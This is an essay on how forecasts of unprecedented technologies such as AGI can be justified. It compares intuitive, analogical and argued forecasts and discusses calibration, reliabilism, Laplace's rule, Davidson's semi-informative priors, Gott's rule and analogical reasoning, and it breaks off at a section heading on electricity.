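# Intuition and argument in forecasts of unprecedented technologies

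## What separates an intuitive forecast from an argued one

Technology forecasting means predicting when a new technology will arrive, how well it will work or what it will change. The past is often a fair guide. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many houses will burn next year by counting how many burned in earlier years. Nobody can do this for some technologies, because nothing close enough to them has ever existed, but people still forecast them, and governments, companies and individuals act on the results. The main case at present is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival are based on expert intuition, comparison with older technologies, and explicit arguments and models, and they differ by decades.

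### One number, reached in three ways

Imagine three people who each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

One forecaster is a researcher with twenty years in the field. She has seen some problems solved quickly and others prove stubborn, and even odds that the technology will arrive by 2035 feels right to her. She can give a few reasons when asked, but she admits that they aren't enough to justify the number.

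Another is a historian, who reasons from the adoption of electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy institute RAND, reviews research that found large productivity gains across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The historian takes the midpoint, thirty years, and counts from 2005, when he thinks machine learning had become an ordinary tool at large web companies.

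The last is a modeller, who multiplies three probabilities. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the computing power used to train AI will keep growing at about its present rate until 2035. If it does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that this will be enough for AGI, and if it is enough, a 90% chance that some company will build the system in time. The product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, or about 50%.

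A listener can check almost nothing in a researcher's intuitive forecast, but can check the researcher's record and motives. The listener can look at how her earlier predictions turned out, whether she ever got quick feedback in her work when she was wrong, and whether she gains from being believed.

The historian gives a listener more to evaluate, including an obvious weakness. The factory lag shows how long an existing technology took to raise output, but the question was when AGI will first exist. Sarma and colleagues add that software can spread almost instantly over the internet, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch.

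A listener can dispute one of the modeller's premises and calculate how much the forecast changes. Someone who gives the middle step a 40% chance instead of 70% gets 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 29%, rather than 50%. A listener can also dispute the model's structure. It leaves out any route to AGI that needs no further growth in computing power, so if such routes exist, 50% is too low.

These are examples of three kinds of forecast. An *intuition-based forecast* is one whose holder cannot fully state the reasons that produced it. An *analogical forecast* predicts that what happened in one or more similar cases will happen in a new one. An *argument-based forecast* follows from stated premises that others can check one by one, whether they are set out in a quantitative model or a careful prose argument. These definitions do not depend on accuracy, so the researcher's feeling may turn out to be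 right even if the modeller's product is badly wrong.

An analogy, unlike an intuition, names its source case, so critics can challenge the comparison. The two are easy to confuse because both lack the modeller's chain of steps. The researcher's feeling may also come from past cases, perhaps from a memory of earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment, but unless she names one, a listener has nothing to compare with AGI. If she did name one, she would be making an analogical forecast and would have to explain why she chose that case over others. Choosing the set of past cases, the *reference class*, is a problem in its own right.

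### How real forecasts mix the three

Most real forecasts mix intuition and argument more than the invented ones do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the more detailed attempts to model AI progress, states that data support only some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, set one growth rate partly by deferring to two colleagues' subjective sense of it. The invented modeller's 70% is probably a feeling too, but her argument shows where the feeling enters and how much her forecast depends on it.

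Arguments also shape intuitions. The AI Futures Project describes a method it calls "intuition informed by arguments". A person weighs many considerations, such as whether current systems lack common sense or the ability to keep learning, and reaches a judgement whose full reasoning nobody could write out. Years later, that person may remember the judgement but few of the considerations.

Shane Legg's forecast of AGI may be an argued one, though it looks like an insider's hunch when the number is given alone. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The AI Futures Project lists him among the people who, in about 2000, put AGI in the late 2020s by comparing the growth of computing power with the number of operations the brain performs each second. His current figure may well be based on that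 calculation, but a listener who hears only "65%" can't tell how much it still depends on it.

One danger of compressed experience is that forecasters may acquire intuitions that they can see are useful without knowing where they came from, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions about next year, but someone who has absorbed it without noticing may keep applying it to questions about the next thirty years, where it could be a bad one.

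Forecasters also distinguish between the *outside view*, in which they forecast from the record of similar cases, and the *inside view*, in which they forecast from the workings of the case itself. Sempere illustrates both with a person who is thinking of founding a start-up. She can look up a *base rate*, meaning how often an outcome occurred in some set of past cases, such as how often start-ups, new businesses in general, or her own friends' start-ups succeed. She can also break the path to success into steps and give each a probability. The invented historian takes an outside view based on a single case, and the modeller takes an inside view. But the two views correspond only loosely to these three kinds, because a calculation from base rates is also an argument, and the researcher's feeling could reflect either sort of evidence.

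### Degrees of precedent

Here, an *unprecedented technology* is one whose arrival or effects can't be estimated from past frequencies because no earlier case is similar enough. This is a matter of degree. The start-up founder has thousands of earlier cases, while the historian has only a handful of technologies that spread through whole economies, each in different circumstances.

The statistician Nate Silver devised a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) applies it to AI. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for an epoch, such as the rise of humans. A forecaster who expects AI to resemble credit cards has many precedents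 to consult, while one who expects something like the rise of humans has almost none. In spring 2026 the institute's panel of experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Experts who disagree about how much AI will matter therefore also disagree, in effect, about how much they can learn from the past.

The parts of a forecast can differ in the same way. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a forecast of next year's figure can draw on a long record. Nobody has a record of how much computing power AGI requires. Of the two probabilities the modeller multiplies, only the 80% has even a loose precedent.

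### Calibration and the Brier score

Once outcomes are known, anyone can grade a forecaster's *track record*, meaning how past forecasts compared with what happened. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

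Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, so her calibration is perfect. Each of the seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so her Brier score is (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21. A colleague who gives 90% to the seven events that happen and 10% to the three that don't gets a better score, 0.01, because he distinguished between the two groups. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of what happens.

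Even this measure works less well for rare events. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a true chance of 2% a year. In every year without one, a person who says 0% scores better than a person who correctly says 2%, and the catastrophe takes fifty years on average to arrive. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the correct forecaster's average score is only slightly better, at 0.0196 against 0.0200 (lower is better).

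Nobody can compute either measure for AGI, because it has not arrived and so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecaster has a resolved forecast of it. Waiting until the end of 2035 would not help much to compare the three invented forecasters. Calibration requires a frequency, which a single event can't meaningfully provide. A lone forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI has come by then, so all three would tie. They could build up records on related questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

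### AI timelines and the meaning of AGI

*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A full timeline spreads probability over many years, and "50% by 2035" gives only the median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. Another forecaster could have the same median but consider 2028 very unlikely.

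The date also depends on what counts as AGI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. That same month, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a lower bar, which was doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists.

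Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts as much as large ones. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without human help, and about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the December 2024 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2042 and the second by 2098. The survey's authors are unsure why the dates differ.

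Conditions attached to a forecast are easier to miss than definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defined its target unusually exactly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050. But the question told experts to assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert thought that only 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is rough because the medians come from separate answers. The AI Futures Project's dates now depend on a different assumption, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

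Ord thinks the word AGI is useful when AGI is still far off, though some people conclude that it is useless. He compares forecasters to hikers climbing a mountain into cloud, who can't say which step will take them into it but know they will get there, and bring ropes. The word works badly near the edge of the cloud, where Ord thinks AI may now be. When comparing forecasts, it helps to ask which milestone each person has in mind. Sarma and colleagues note that an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

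### Epistemic standing

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The rest raises the question of *epistemic standing*, or what the source of a forecast gives someone reason to believe. This may differ for the person who holds the forecast and the person who hears it.

If twenty years of work have trained the researcher's judgement, she may be entitled to rely on it even if she can't give reasons for her forecast. Her listener has only her word, and needs separate grounds for thinking that intuitions like hers tend to be right. A listener who examines the modeller's premises and accepts them has the same reasons for believing the forecast as she does, and needs to trust her only where a premise was itself an intuition.

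When Kokotajlo's model gave later dates than his intuition did, he decided that the intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He still gave the intuition some weight because it had worked "pretty well over the years", and he cites *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario that he wrote almost entirely from intuition. Other people can share his reason for trusting his intuition to the extent that they can compare his published predictions, including the misses, with events.

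A public forecast may also differ from what the speaker believes. In December 2025, Hassabis said human-level AI was five to ten years away; the following October, he said two to three. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links the change partly to progress with AI agents, and adds that he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. His audience therefore has to guess how much of the urgency reflects what he believes.

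Disagreement among experts is another problem for intuitive forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A listener who hears two such people give dates twenty years apart can't settle the matter by deferring to experience, because both have it. Once the two experts have heard each other, they can't settle it by relying on their own experience either.

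## How a forecast can be justified before anything like it has happened

When two experts' intuitions conflict, one way to choose between them is to ask whose beliefs come from a process that usually gets things right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this the test of whether any belief is justified. His 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" was a turning point in the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). On his view, called *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the mental process behind it has a high *truth-ratio*, meaning most of the beliefs it produces are true. Perception, memory and good reasoning pass this test, while wishful thinking and guesswork fail it.

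### Reliability without a track record

A forecast of 50% is neither true nor false, so it needs a slightly different test. Frank Ramsey sketched one in 1926. According to one of the Gifford Lectures, he held that the reasonable degree of belief is roughly the proportion of cases in which the habit behind the belief leads to the truth. This test is close to calibration and, like calibration, requires a run of similar cases.

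It is hard to say which cases are similar. The hypothetical researcher's "50% by 2035" is a judgement by an experienced scientist, about AI, and about an invention that may be a decade away. She may be excellent at judging AI experiments but poor at judging distant inventions. Reliabilists call this the *generality problem*, because the process that produces a belief belongs to many types, each with its own proportion of true beliefs. The narrowest type here, predicting dates for unprecedented technologies, has almost no track record.

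The test also applies to arguments. Goldman held that an inference justifies its conclusion only if the beliefs it starts from were already justified. The hypothetical modeller's multiplication is as reliable as any process can be, but if one of her inputs was a guess, her answer is no better supported than that guess.

A process can also be reliable without anyone knowing that it is. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Through clairvoyance, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism counts this belief as justified because a reliable process produced it, but BonJour thought it clearly wasn't. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs using mental lists of processes that have worked or failed, and that clairvoyance resembles processes on the list of failures. Long-range technology forecasting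 is probably on neither list for most people, so they judge it by whatever it seems to resemble.

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, made a more general objection to intuition. He was writing about the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence, such as the sense that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. His main example, as Irikefe describes it in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, was Galileo's telescope. When critics asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were artefacts of the telescope, the right response was to point it at objects of known size and shape. To test an intuition in this way, a philosopher would need some other way to find out the truth about knowledge or justice, and would then have no use for the intuition. Cummins concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed"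 and is therefore worthless as evidence.

His objection seems to apply even more strongly to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Only its arrival can show whether a predicted date was right, and by then nobody needs the forecast.

The usual reply is that Cummins demands too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition points out that if every source of belief needs another to certify it, the chain of certification never ends. Perception and memory would fail this requirement along with intuition. Irikefe gives the example of an eye test, whose result depends on the eyesight of the specialist who gives it. Brian Weatherson answers that the senses can at least check one another, as when touch confirms sight, whereas intuition has no separate parts that could do so. Irikefe responds that this still uses one uncertified source to certify another.

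The reply defeats the demand for certification in advance, but I don't think it rescues intuitive forecasts of AGI.

People use their eyes and memories all day and soon discover many of their mistakes, for example when they reach for a cup that isn't there. A researcher who gives a wrong date for AGI may not find out for decades. She can accept that some sources of belief don't need to be proven reliable before she trusts them, and still have a specific reason to doubt her intuition about when AGI will arrive.

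Irikefe cites Edouard Machery's observation that Galileo had tested his telescope successfully on towers and other objects on earth, but never on lunar mountains. One opponent, Martin Horky, suggested that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues describe a looser standard, *extrapolative calibration*, which means testing a source where the answers are available, then arguing that it should work where they aren't. A forecaster can test her judgement on questions about next year, but her record supports her date for AGI only to the extent that the same habits of judgement work for both kinds of question.

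Some of a researcher's intuitions need less support than others. Goldman (2002), in *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence*, argues that intuitions about whether something falls under a concept are evidence about the speaker's own concept. If a researcher feels that a certain chatbot isn't AGI, that is good evidence of what she means by "AGI". Her intuition about when AGI will arrive concerns laboratories, chips and money rather than her own concept, so Goldman's argument doesn't apply to it.

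### Exploratory engineering

A forecaster with no track record may still know how a technology would work. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a method for such cases that he calls *exploratory engineering*. The forecaster starts from established physical law and works out what someone with better tools could build. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's description of the method's subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to "the time-bound consequences of human actions".

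Drexler's main example is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that nobody could make large aerospace vehicles in the early twentieth century. But engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly well. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

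The central calculation is short. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains as

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Reaching orbit takes roughly 9 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and a chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at roughly 3. The natural logarithm of the ratio of starting mass to final mass must therefore equal 3, which makes the ratio about 20. Propellant would take up 95% of a single-stage rocket, leaving 5% for tanks, engines and cargo. If two stages each supply half the speed, the ratio for each is only about 4.5, and propellant makes up 78% of the mass when each stage ignites. An engineer who knows what aluminium tanks weigh can see that the two-stage rocket is feasible.

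None of these quantities is a date. Tsiolkovsky published the equation in 1903 and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957, but the calculation would have been just as correct if the satellite had flown in 1930 or never flown. Writers in Drexler's own field accept this limit. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, calls the precise path and timetable of nanotechnology unpredictable because they depend on what people choose to work on. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reject the idea that technologies arrive on a more or less fixed schedule whatever anyone wants or does.

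To get from "this device is possible" to "it will exist by 2040", a forecaster needs extra premises about what people will do. Suppose a careful design makes her 95% sure that the device is physically possible. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the tools to make it will exist in time and, if they do, a 40% chance that someone will pay for it. Her forecast is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 19%. Certainty about the physics would raise it only to 20%. Nearly all her uncertainty about the date comes from the other two estimates, which she can't derive from physics.

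Forecasts can give firm dates when physical law rules something out. No probe launched in 2037 will reach the nearest star by 2040, because the star is more than four light-years away. One sound design is enough to show that something is possible, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is impossible. People can disagree even about whether something is possible when its design depends on complicated chemistry. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's molecular assemblers could not work as described, and the two debated it in print in 2003 without reaching agreement.

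The Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announces a lecture by Drexler, describes the questions this method can answer as "limited yet illuminating". The method is more limited for AGI than for rockets. The human brain is strong evidence that a physical system can have general intelligence, but nobody has an equation that relates AGI to measurable inputs the way Tsiolkovsky's relates a rocket's speed to its mass. Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was also an argument from mechanism, and it didn't include a date either.

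### Laplace's rule

Another approach is to assume almost nothing about how AGI would work and count the years in which people have tried and failed to build it. This gives a *prior*, the probability someone assigns before considering more specific evidence.

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the standard method for a different problem, which was to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you have seen it rise on each of the past N days and know nothing else about the universe. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 80% after three sunrises. Dividing successes by observations would give 100%, which is clearly too confident after only three.

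The same reasoning gives the chance of success on the next trial after n failures in a row. Each possible value x of the unknown chance has a weight proportional to (1 − x)ⁿ, and the average of x under those weights is 1/(n + 2). This is easy to remember as the share of successes when one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added to the n real failures.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year as a trial and started in 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth and, by most accounts, founded the field of AI. That gives 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66 and the chance of failure is 65/66. If that year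 fails, the chance that the following one does too is 66/67, and so on. Over 16 years the product is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

Davidson didn't believe this number. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so it implies that AI researchers had even odds of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance of doing so in their first ten. The results also depend on how long a trial lasts, which should be irrelevant. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

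### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, which he calls the *first-trial probability*, p. In its simplest form, his rule gives the chance of success after n failures as

1 / (1/p + n).

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2) again. Davidson's central choice for p was 1/300, which gives a chance of 1/364 for the year after 2020. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

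The 20% and the 4% come from the same evidence, 64 years without AGI, and differ only because they use different values of p. The table applies the formula to several values of p, and its last column gives the probability, as of 1956, of 64 straight years of failure under each value.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI in the next 16 years | Chance, as of 1956, of 64 failures |
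|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 61% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 82% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 94% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3064 | 0.5% | 98% |

The last column shows that the 64 failures count heavily against Laplace's 1/2, since anyone who started with that value should have found them very surprising. But they are only weak evidence for 1/1000 over 1/100, even though the forecasts from those two values differ sixfold. Someone who began with equal confidence in each would have only 61% confidence in 1/1000 and 39% in 1/100 after the 64 failures.

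This undermines the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because people have failed to build it for so long. At p = 1/1000, the forecast chance of success within 16 years was already only 1.6% in 1956, and 64 years of failure lower it only to 1.5%. The chance of success doesn't reach 50% until after 999 years of effort. A sceptic who uses this value of p is therefore confident almost entirely because of a belief about difficulty that they held before seeing the evidence.

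So a great deal depends on how Davidson chose p. He used four reference classes:

- *Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.* Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, his conservative estimate was a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to p = 1/300. His optimistic estimate was 1/50. He considered this class the most relevant.
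- *Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.* He supposed there were ten and expected fewer than half of one to arrive in a decade, which suggests p below 1/100.
- *Developments that transformed work and society.* He assumed that history contained two, and derived an upper limit of 1/130.
- *Notable mathematical conjectures.* AI Impacts had found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. These were the best data of the four, but Davidson thought them the least relevant.

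He used these to choose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for p. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He had picked these classes because he could derive constraints from them, not because they were the most relevant. He called the priors "semi-informative" because his p is a judgement partly informed by history.

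His headline figure was higher than 4% because he used two other definitions of a trial besides a year. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far, his central estimate for 2036 becomes 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, the estimate becomes 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so many such trials would fit into the next 16 years. He set the initial weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. After he adjusted the weights for the failures so far, the result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

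Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) presents the framework as a sequence of trials that each either succeed or fail. A commenter on LessWrong, where the article also appeared, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. Davidson's reply is that a forecaster can first choose the chance of success over a longer period, say 10% in the first 20 years, and use it to work out p, the chance that the first trial succeeds. Defining trials as months instead of years then lowers p but hardly changes the forecast. This only partly answers the objection, because the forecaster still needs a basis for the 10%.

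The 8% is best read today as a historical starting point. Davidson asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving, though he acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence. It could raise or lower the forecast. He thought it might rule out AGI before the end of 2025, in which case his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Shane Legg took into account years of progress that Davidson's isolated forecaster never hears about, so their forecasts are not directly comparable.

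### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a prior that doesn't require a choice of p. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that he was a random observer, at no special moment in the history of whatever he was observing. If so, there is a 50% chance that the thing is in the first half of its life and will therefore last at least as long again. More generally, the probability that it will last at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y).

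In 2020 the search for AGI was 64 years old, and another 16 years is a quarter of that. Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, that the search would last another 16 years, which leaves a 20% chance that it would end by 2036. This nearly matches Laplace's answer because Laplace's rule approaches Gott's as the trials get shorter. The 20% also includes any chance that people give up the search.

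Gott's formula gives a 95% chance that something will continue for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. In one of several tests reported in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he applied it to the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. It was right in 295 of the 312 cases decided by 2003, or 94.55%. The formula was well calibrated in this test, but its ranges are very wide. For the search for AGI in 2020, it gives a range of about 20 months to about 2,500 years.

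Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation fails because it holds only for something whose age is unknown. Once observers learn the age, they should base their forecast on how long they already thought such things last, excluding durations shorter than that age. Gott's rule is right only if the thing has no identifiable time scale. Caves's example is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Under Gott's rule, they had a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating them as one of 30 equally good teams gave 26%. They won in 2005, though one win can't settle which method was better. Davidson's simpler example is a month-old building, which nobody should expect to stand for only about another month.

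Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a modest version of Gott's rule. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers sees one that started minutes ago and another that has been going for years. It seems reasonable to expect the older one to last longer. Monton and Kierland stress that Gott meant his rule only for cases with no other information about duration. He wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see its beginning. Davidson's reference classes provide information about duration, however weak, so anyone who accepts them has a reason to prefer Davidson's prior to Gott's.

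Even the idea of a random observer involves choosing a group to draw the observer from. In a comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum reader pointed out that far more people take an interest in AI timing now than in 1956. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, so a random member of that group should expect AGI much sooner than Gott's formula suggests. In *Against the Copernicans* (Crooked Timber, 2007), a philosopher generally opposes attempts to get precise probabilities from so little data, and some people would rather hold an *imprecise credence*, a range of probabilities with none singled out.

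### What a distrustful listener can check

Davidson's report came with his formula, his reference classes, reviews by three academics and a tool in which readers can enter their own inputs. With time counted in years, a reader who suspects him of playing down the chance of AGI can set p to 1/50 and get 12%, while one who thinks he exaggerates it can set p to 1/1000 and get 1.5%. Both can learn how far a view about difficulty should move the forecast without having to trust Davidson.

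A listener who hears only an intuition has nothing to adjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition, philosophers who treat intuitions as evidence hold that having one provides initial justification to "the person in whom it occurs". The listener isn't that person, so she needs another kind of evidence. Norman's friends could get it by writing down where he says the President is each day and checking the news. The invented researcher's listeners can check her forecasts for next year in the same way, but they can't yet check her date for AGI.

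Publishing an argument doesn't remove the need for trust entirely. Anyone can confirm that 1 − 363/379 is about 4% without knowing whether 1/300 was a sensible choice. An author may also omit a consideration that would have changed the result. Many readers can't judge a premise about chip production or the history of technology, so they have to rely on someone who can, though that person doesn't have to be the author.

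## What analogies and reference classes can support

Davidson chose his first-trial probability partly by comparing AGI with earlier inventions, and the hypothetical historian got his thirty years by comparing it with electricity. A reader can check Davidson's arithmetic in a minute, but not whether AGI belongs in the same group as those inventions. Philosophers of science have long studied why only some comparisons lead to true conclusions, and their work applies fairly directly to comparisons with AI.

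### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a case people already understand, the *source*, to draw a conclusion about a case they want to know about, the *target*. The two share known features, and the source has a further feature, so the arguer concludes that the target may have it too. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that there may be life on other planets. Like Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Earth has life, so perhaps they do too.

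The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for each case. *Horizontal* relations run across the table and are similarities between the two cases, such as both planets having moons. *Vertical* relations run down a column and connect features of a single case, such as Earth's distance from the sun and its having life. Hesse thought that a good argument needs a causal vertical relation in the source case. Reid listed several similarities but didn't show that they are the reason Earth has life.

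A closer match between the two cases in an analogy can make the conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles Mars today more than it resembles Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life there now.

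Paul Bartha, a philosopher who built on Hesse's work, proposed two requirements. The arguer must be able to state the *prior association*, which is the connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature. There must also be *potential for generalisation*, meaning some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no critical difference that would break it. Suppose a mathematician knows that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and guesses that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Under Bartha's requirements, a critic should go through the proof for squares and ask whether anything it relies on is missing in three dimensions, rather than count the ways squares resemble cubes.

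People use some analogies only to show that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. He knew that metal points attract electricity and asked whether they would attract lightning too. He didn't give a probability, and ended with "Let the experiment be made." Many analogies about AI also justify only further investigation. If someone shows that AI resembles electricity in important ways, slow adoption like electricity's becomes a serious possibility, but calling it 70% likely takes further evidence.

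### Norton's facts of analogy

John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues instead that facts about the subject justify an analogical inference. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and merged with the lit area, much as sunlight on earth reaches mountain peaks at sunrise and then spreads to the plains. He concluded that the moon has mountains and calculated that the highest rose about four miles.

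Norton argues that Galileo's inference works because the moving dark patches on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Once Galileo accepted that fact, he needed only geometry. The earth was a convenient illustration, but he could also have used a head turning towards a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first.

Other analogies looked just as good but failed. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows, so early physicists concluded that heat is a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can be converted into work. Norton points out that a general warning about weak analogies would not have helped the early physicists, because their analogy seemed strong until new facts came in.

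Engineers test some analogies by measurement. When hot gas flows through a pipe, friction with the walls slows it and the cooler walls take heat from it. Friction is much easier to measure than heat loss, so engineers use an equation called the Reynolds analogy to estimate heat loss from friction. They found by experiment that it is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow and fails when the flow is smooth.

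According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norton's theory provides no useful criteria for most analogical arguments, because the fact underlying the analogy is often unclear or is itself what the argument is meant to establish. Most comparisons between AI and older technologies have this problem. Norton's approach still suggests finding out what made the older technology fast or slow and then looking for the same cause in AI.

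### Electricity as a guide to the spread of AI

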